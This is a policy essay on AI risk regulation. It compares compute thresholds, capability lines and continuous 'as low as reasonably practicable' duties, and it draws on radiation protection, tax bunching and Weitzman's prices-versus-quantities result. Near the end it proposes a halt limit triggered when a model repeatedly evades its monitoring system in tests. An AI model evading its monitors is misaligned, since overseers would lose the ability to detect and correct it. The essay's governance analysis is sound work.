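The leading companies have shown that they will accept short delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Each company chose how long to wait. Under shared limits, a company might have to wait years for monitoring research to catch up, and Anthropic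 dropped its promise to pause partly because it feared a wait that long.

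## What the cases share and where they differ

Nearly all of the eight cases combine fixed thresholds with a duty that still applies between or above them. They differ more in who estimates the risk and in how quickly anyone can change the rule.

| Case | Quantity measured | Lines | Duty between or above the lines | Who estimates the risk | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American radiation protection | Dose in rem | Yearly limits for workers and the public | ALARA, which the NRC proposes to replace with fixed steps | The regulator sets the risk per rem and operators measure doses | Rulemaking with public comment |
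| British safety law | Yearly risk of death, often judged without numbers | Upper and lower bounds of the tolerable band | ALARP | The employer, checked by inspectors | Court rulings, guidance and new good practice |
| Laws on reasonable risk reduction | Likely harm against the cost of precautions | Lists of high-risk uses, or 10^26 operations | Reasonable care or acceptable risk | The developer, then a regulator or court | Court rulings and technical standards |
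| European 10^25 threshold | Training compute, then capabilities | 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, plus each company's risk tiers | Keep systemic risk acceptable | The developer, checked by the AI Office | The Commission can amend it |
| American 10^26 threshold | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | Publish and follow a framework | The developer | Mostly new legislation |
| Anthropic's policy | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | A few capability thresholds | Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic rewrites it |
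| Expected-harm thresholds (proposed) | Dollars or deaths a year | A level of added harm, converted into capabilities | None | Researchers and panels of experts | New data and better risk models |
| Limits on pretraining loss (proposed) | Pretraining loss | A series of limits | None for existing models | Companies measure loss, but nobody has a mandate to judge safeguards | A limit lifts when monitoring reaches a milestone |

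The lines mostly determine which developers have duties and when someone must stop, while the duties determine how much safety is enough. Even British law, the most continuous of the eight, has a line at each end of the tolerable band. The two proposals come closest to using lines alone. The American state laws add a duty to keep assessing and reporting risk, but not to reduce it.

Nuclear regulators set the acceptable level of risk themselves. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* gives the American limits as less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year and less than a one in a million chance of a large release of radiation. In most of the AI cases, the developer chooses the acceptable level and judges its own compliance.

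### What each form of rule costs

A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose an AI system with capability c would cause expected harm of H = 10 × 2^(c/10) million dollars a year without safeguards, so the harm doubles with every ten points of capability. Spending s million dollars a year on safeguards cuts the harm to H × e^(−s/20). The total cost to society is the spending plus the remaining harm.

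This total is lowest when one more dollar of safeguards prevents exactly one dollar of harm. That happens at s = 20 ln(H/20), which always leaves $20 million of harm. If H is below 20, the best spending is zero. An ideal continuous duty would require the best amount of spending for each level of capability.

By comparison, a rule with a single line at c = 40 requires no spending below the line and $41.6 million above it, which is the best amount for a system exactly at the line. The table gives total costs in millions of dollars.

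| Capability | Harm without safeguards | Ideal continuous duty | One line at 40 | Steps at 20, 40 and 60 | Continuous duty if everyone underestimates harm eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 149 | 60 | 149 | 89 | 149 |
| 50 | 320 | 75 | 82 | 82 | 174 |
| 70 | 1,280 | 103 | 202 | 109 | 202 |

The single line works badly for systems just below 40 or far above it, but adds little cost at 50. Adding a step at 60, with $69.3 million of required spending, reduces the total at c = 70 from $202 million to $109 million. Another step at 20, with $13.9 million, reduces the total at c = 39 from $149 million to $89 million. For systems with capabilities spread evenly from 10 to 70, the average total is $303 million with no rule, $88 million with one line, $78 million with two steps and $69 million with three. The average under the ideal duty is $62 million, so even one well-placed line achieves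 almost nine tenths of the possible saving.

The ideal duty also depends on someone knowing H. If everyone underestimates it eightfold, the estimate at c = 39 is below $20 million, so the duty requires nothing and does no better than the line. At c = 50 it does much worse than the line, because developers spend only $13.9 million.

Bad estimates can also lead to badly placed lines. A regulator who made the same eightfold mistake would have put the line at 70 instead of 40, and a system at 69 could then cause $1.2 billion of harm a year with no safeguards. A line protects against a developer's mistakes only if whoever sets it knows more than the developer or is more cautious.

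### Precision and predictability

Critics of continuous duties say that companies cannot tell in advance what these duties require. A distinction from legal theory in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) helps to explain this problem. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while courts or regulators settle the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard.

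The other distinction comes from Adam Kolber's *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). In a smooth law, a gradual change in conduct produces a gradual change in the legal consequence. In a bumpy law, a small change in conduct can produce a large change in the consequence. Kolber's *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016) gives the example of an Arkansas law under which selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, while selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing. A flat speeding fine of $100 is also bumpy, but a fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the limit is fairly smooth. Both fines are rules, so a law can be smooth and still tell people in advance what the penalty will be.

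| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Bumpy** | Duties above 10^26 operations | New York's original ban on unreasonable risk, read as a limit |
| **Smooth** | A fixed price per person-rem | ALARP |

The complaint about unpredictability therefore applies to ALARP because it is a standard, not because it is smooth. A legislature could write a smooth rule for AI, such as a minimum safety budget that rises with test scores. But it would have to know how fast the budget should rise, since a precise formula can still set the wrong budget.

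Kolber accepts that bumpy laws can be worth having because they make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give clear notice. Such laws are riskier when lawmakers don't know what follows from putting a line in one place rather than another. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2021) compares this to picking out the "tall" women in a line of 100 without knowing whether the purpose is reaching a shelf or playing professional basketball. If a smooth law starts in slightly the wrong place, its effects are only slightly wrong. Legislators who chose 10^25 and 10^26 largely lacked this knowledge, since nobody had shown that expected harm changes at either figure.

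Rules usually take more effort to write than standards but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often. Suppose a detailed rule costs $20 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while judging a model individually costs $1 million. The rule becomes cheaper after 22 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. At the roughly 37 new models a year this forecast implies, and at these hypothetical costs, regulators could rewrite the rule from scratch every year and still spend less than they would judging each model individually. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the forecast implies about 22 a year, so the two approaches would cost roughly the same.

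### Prices and quantities

Environmental economists have long debated whether to charge companies for pollution or to limit how much they emit. A charge fixes the cost of the last unit of pollution but leaves the total uncertain, while a limit does the reverse. ALARA with a price per person-rem works like a charge, and a dose limit restricts quantity.

Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that whether a regulator does better to set a price or a quantity depends on two slopes. C is how fast the cost of each further reduction rises, B is how fast its benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about costs. In the standard version of the result, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is σ²(C − B)/(2C²). With C = 1 and σ² = 4, a price is better by 2 if B is 0 and worse by 6 if B is 4.

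Under the linear no-threshold model, each person-rem avoided is worth the same, so B is zero and a price is always at least as good as a limit. This is a strong argument for pricing routine radiation doses. If AI risk instead climbs steeply, the benefit of each further reduction falls quickly as the risk comes down, and a limit becomes more attractive because a small overshoot does a lot of damage. A mixed scheme, with a moderate price at low risk and a prohibitive one near a limit, will often work better than either alone.

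Hill (2024) points out in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* that Weitzman's result assumes a regulator can assign probabilities to the possible cost and damage curves. Nobody can do this credibly for an AI catastrophe. A regulator can still use the theorem to see which facts would favour a limit, but not to decide where to set one.

### Behaviour just below a line

A tax threshold can be a kink, where the tax rate on each further dollar rises, or a notch, where the whole tax bill jumps. Economists count how many taxpayers cluster around these thresholds to estimate how strongly people respond to taxes (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, 2022). Kleven reports in *Bunching* (2016) that researchers now also apply the method to social insurance, education and regulation.

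A compute threshold is a notch, because one more operation brings the full set of duties. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute is worth $100 million to a developer, with value rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If crossing 10^25 FLOP costs $5 million in duties, a developer that would otherwise have used between 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP does better by stopping just below the threshold. If the duties cost $30 million, the upper end of that range rises to about 2 × 10^25. But if the duties phased in at $30 million for each tenfold increase, more compute would always be worth buying, so no developer would have a reason to stop at the threshold.

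Developers may find it easier than taxpayers to aim for a precise total, because they plan their training runs in advance. But such targeting would be hard to detect in the data. If 30 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across a hundredfold range of compute around a threshold, fewer than one would be expected to fall within 10 percent below it. Finding two there would not prove that developers had aimed for that range, especially since the European count allows errors of 30 percent.

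Efficient training can also look like an attempt to avoid regulation. Anthropic trained many of its 2026 models with considerably fewer than 10^26 operations, the American threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have had little reason to go so far below it, so better training methods are the likelier explanation.

### False reassurance and measurement

A developer can also produce a dangerous model below a threshold without trying to evade it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times as much computation for each answer. One possible fix is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use extra computation well. Counting the computation used for answers toward the threshold would be harder, because the same model would be above the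 threshold for one user and below it for another.

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), setting a threshold below the level of the leading models is the most cautious option but may burden harmless models. A threshold at that level may cover some models that are already dangerous, and a higher one leaves regulators waiting for abilities that are hard to predict.

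Continuous duties can give false reassurance as well. A company that has done everything reasonably practicable may still run a very high risk if every effective safeguard is too expensive or has yet to be invented. British law addresses this by setting an upper limit to the tolerable band, above which an employer normally has to stop the activity.

A threshold requires one reliable number, while a continuous duty requires an estimate of how much harm each safeguard would prevent. That is often easier than estimating total harm. For example, evaluators can compare how many attacks succeed with and without a filter, even if they don't know how many people will try an attack. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the remaining harm is tolerable.

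### Enforcement, small firms and rising costs

It is easy to prove that a company never published a framework, but proving that it should have bought another safeguard takes expert witnesses. Britain makes this easier by putting the burden of proof on the employer, but officials still have to read and understand the employer's case. If one thorough review took half a person-year, the 36 people who evaluate models for the European Commission could complete 72 reviews a year. Reviewing each of the 165 models in the 2028 forecast twice a year would take 330 reviews.

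The fixed costs of a continuous duty burden small firms most. In the worked example, a system that could do less than $20 million of harm needs no safeguards, but its developer would have to pay for an assessment to find that out. An entry line spares harmless companies this expense, but company size would be a poor basis for it. Bommasani and colleagues note that small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while a general size test would include large companies that are only experimenting with AI. They recommend matching the measure to the rule's purpose, such as revenue to protect start-ups or test results to prevent misuse.

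British and American critics both accuse continuous duties of pushing costs ever higher. Some increases are intended because the danger has grown. In the worked example, the best level of spending rises by $13.9 million each time the potential harm doubles. A ratchet, however, raises spending even when the danger has not changed. At c = 39, a developer pressed to spend $80 million instead of $40 million would prevent only another $17 million of harm.

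A published price would give that developer grounds to refuse. Lines avoid the ratchet but can leave spending too low. A developer at c = 70 that meets the single-line rule is not required to spend another $41.6 million, even though doing so would cut the remaining harm from $160 million to $20 million.

### Keeping up with the technology

A fixed compute threshold can cover more and more models that have fallen behind the best while missing dangerous ones that needed less compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from two in April 2025 to 81 by the end of 2028, but it extrapolated from past trends and could not account for Anthropic's recent efficiency.

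A duty to reduce risk doesn't need amending when training becomes cheaper, but what it requires will keep up with the technology only if someone keeps revising the risk estimates. If developers go on using old estimates, the duty becomes outdated just as a threshold does, and outsiders may not notice because the wording of the law still looks current.

Frequent revision also gives companies and politicians more chances to press for the threshold they want, so a new threshold may reflect lobbying more than evidence. An agency would have less room to give in to this pressure if it had to publish its formula before it knew the results.

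### Where the radiation analogy fails

Radiation protection offers the longest experience with a continuous duty, but AI has no unit like the rem. The NRC can add up doses and put a price on the total, which regulators can't do with capability scores. But British engineers seldom rely on a common unit either, because most ALARP arguments are qualitative. An engineer can justify a second lock without a unit of security. Qualitative arguments work for choosing between safeguards against one danger, but they help little in dividing a budget between bioweapons and fraud.

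Nobody knows how steeply AI harm rises with capability, whereas estimates of the slope for radiation at least start from a measured effect at high doses. A defender of continuous duties can reply that, as in negligence cases, a cheap safeguard against a huge loss is worthwhile on any plausible estimate. When the estimate matters, guessing high may be safer. At c = 39 in the worked example, underestimating harm by a factor of eight adds $89 million to the best total, compared with $24 million for overestimating it by the same factor.

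The British practice of requiring more spending than the expected benefit is one way to guess high. If developers had to spend up to three times the benefit, the total at c = 39 would be $69 million with an accurate estimate and $74 million with one that was eight times too low. Guessing high costs little here, but only because safeguards in the example are cheap. If safety meant giving up a valuable system, overestimating the danger could be very costly.

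AI harms may also be catastrophic and strike many people at once. If ten million people each have an independent one in a million chance of a fatal cancer, about ten will die, and the number will rarely exceed 20. An AI disaster with the same expected toll might have a one in a million chance of killing all ten million. Regulators can learn from the cancers, but they would learn nothing from the disaster until it happened.

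The best reply is to compare AI with reactor accidents instead of routine radiation doses. Nuclear regulators set separate limits for accidents, and Behrens and Özcan report that the French limit for reactor failure is stricter than the American one. But anyone who makes this comparison accepts that rare disasters call for limits too, which weakens the case for a purely continuous approach.

Unlike radiation, attackers respond to safeguards. Suppose an attacker can choose between two routes to causing a $1 billion loss, one with a 10 percent chance of success and the other with an 8 percent chance, and each route costs $40 million to close. Closing only the easier route reduces the expected loss by just $20 million, because the attacker switches to the other. Closing only the harder route does not reduce it at all. A developer that assessed each safeguard separately would reject both, although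 together they cost $80 million and prevent an expected loss of $100 million. Developers should instead assess safeguards as a package and have a skilled team try to defeat them, as some AI safety cases already propose. Attackers can also switch to a competitor's model, so a duty on each developer works best when it covers all of them.

### A hybrid design

The cases suggest starting with a low threshold. The threshold could combine training compute with a company's spending on AI, and an agency could reset it several times a year. Developers above it would only have to notify the agency, run basic tests and report incidents. Because these duties would cost little, developers would have little reason to stay just below the threshold.

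Above the entry line, developers would have to adopt any safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. They would defend their choices in a safety case and revise it whenever the model, its tools or its users changed significantly. To keep requirements from tightening indefinitely, the regulator would publish the point at which a safeguard's cost becomes grossly disproportionate, such as three times the expected benefit.

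Fixed minimum precautions at two or three levels of tested capability would guard against developers underestimating harm. In the worked example, each developer spends the ideal amount by its own estimate or the minimum for its step, whichever is greater. If the estimates are accurate, the minimums change nothing, and the totals at 39, 50 and 70 are the ideal 60, 75 and 103. If developers underestimate harm eightfold, the totals are 89, 82 and 109, compared with 149, 174 and 202 under the duty alone. This works only if someone other than the developers sets the minimums, using better or more cautious estimates.

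The design also needs an upper limit at which the regulator can halt training or release, whatever the benefits. Since nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe well, the limit would have to depend on something observable, such as a model repeatedly evading its monitoring system in tests.

Schuett and colleagues think reporting requirements in this design can already be quite specific, because regulators know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold that information. They would keep testing requirements more general, since the methods change quickly and each developer knows best how to bring out its own models' abilities. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

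Incident reports could gradually improve the estimates of harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms that developers must report, letting users report voluntarily, and widening the list as patterns emerge. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as happens with reactions to vaccines.

### The case against the hybrid

This design depends on a regulator with far more expertise than any government now has. Without one, developers would write long safety cases that nobody could challenge, and the public would believe that someone was controlling the risk. In the worked example, if enforcement of a continuous duty either works perfectly or has no effect, it must work about 89 percent of the time to match the average result of a single line that always works.

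The hybrid's minimum precautions partly answer this objection but raise another. Three well-placed steps already bring the average total down to $69 million, so an ideal duty could save only $7 million more, perhaps less than it would cost to administer. A critic could reasonably conclude that governments should set a few good steps without adding a duty.

The duty to take further precautions arguably matters most where nobody has set a step yet. At c = 90, the three steps leave a total of $229 million, compared with $131 million under the ideal duty. AI is likely to keep moving past the highest step legislators have written, and the duty would apply until they write a higher one.

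Kaminski raises more basic concerns about risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Such regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to fix its problems, instead of asking whether they should use it at all. It handles harms better when they are easy to count, and it can make political choices look technical. For example, a multiplier of three determines how much danger other people must accept for a developer's benefit, though it looks like an engineering detail. Legislators could set the multiplier and the upper limit openly, but both would then be slower to change.

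A gradual duty may also fail to get anyone's attention. Kolber allows that small increases in a criminal sentence might not deter anyone if nobody notices them. Similarly, a board may approve ten small increases in risk when it would have refused the same total increase at once. An upper limit at least forces a decision when the risk reaches it, which is a good reason to keep one even if its exact position is arbitrary.

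These objections are strongest against introducing the whole design at once. Governments could begin with the entry line, incident reports and a few minimum precautions, which need the least expertise. They could enact the continuous duty at the same time but enforce it only against clear failures, such as omitting a cheap safeguard that competitors use, until they have the staff to judge harder cases. The upper limit can't wait as long, because regulators can learn from mistakes only if those mistakes are survivable.
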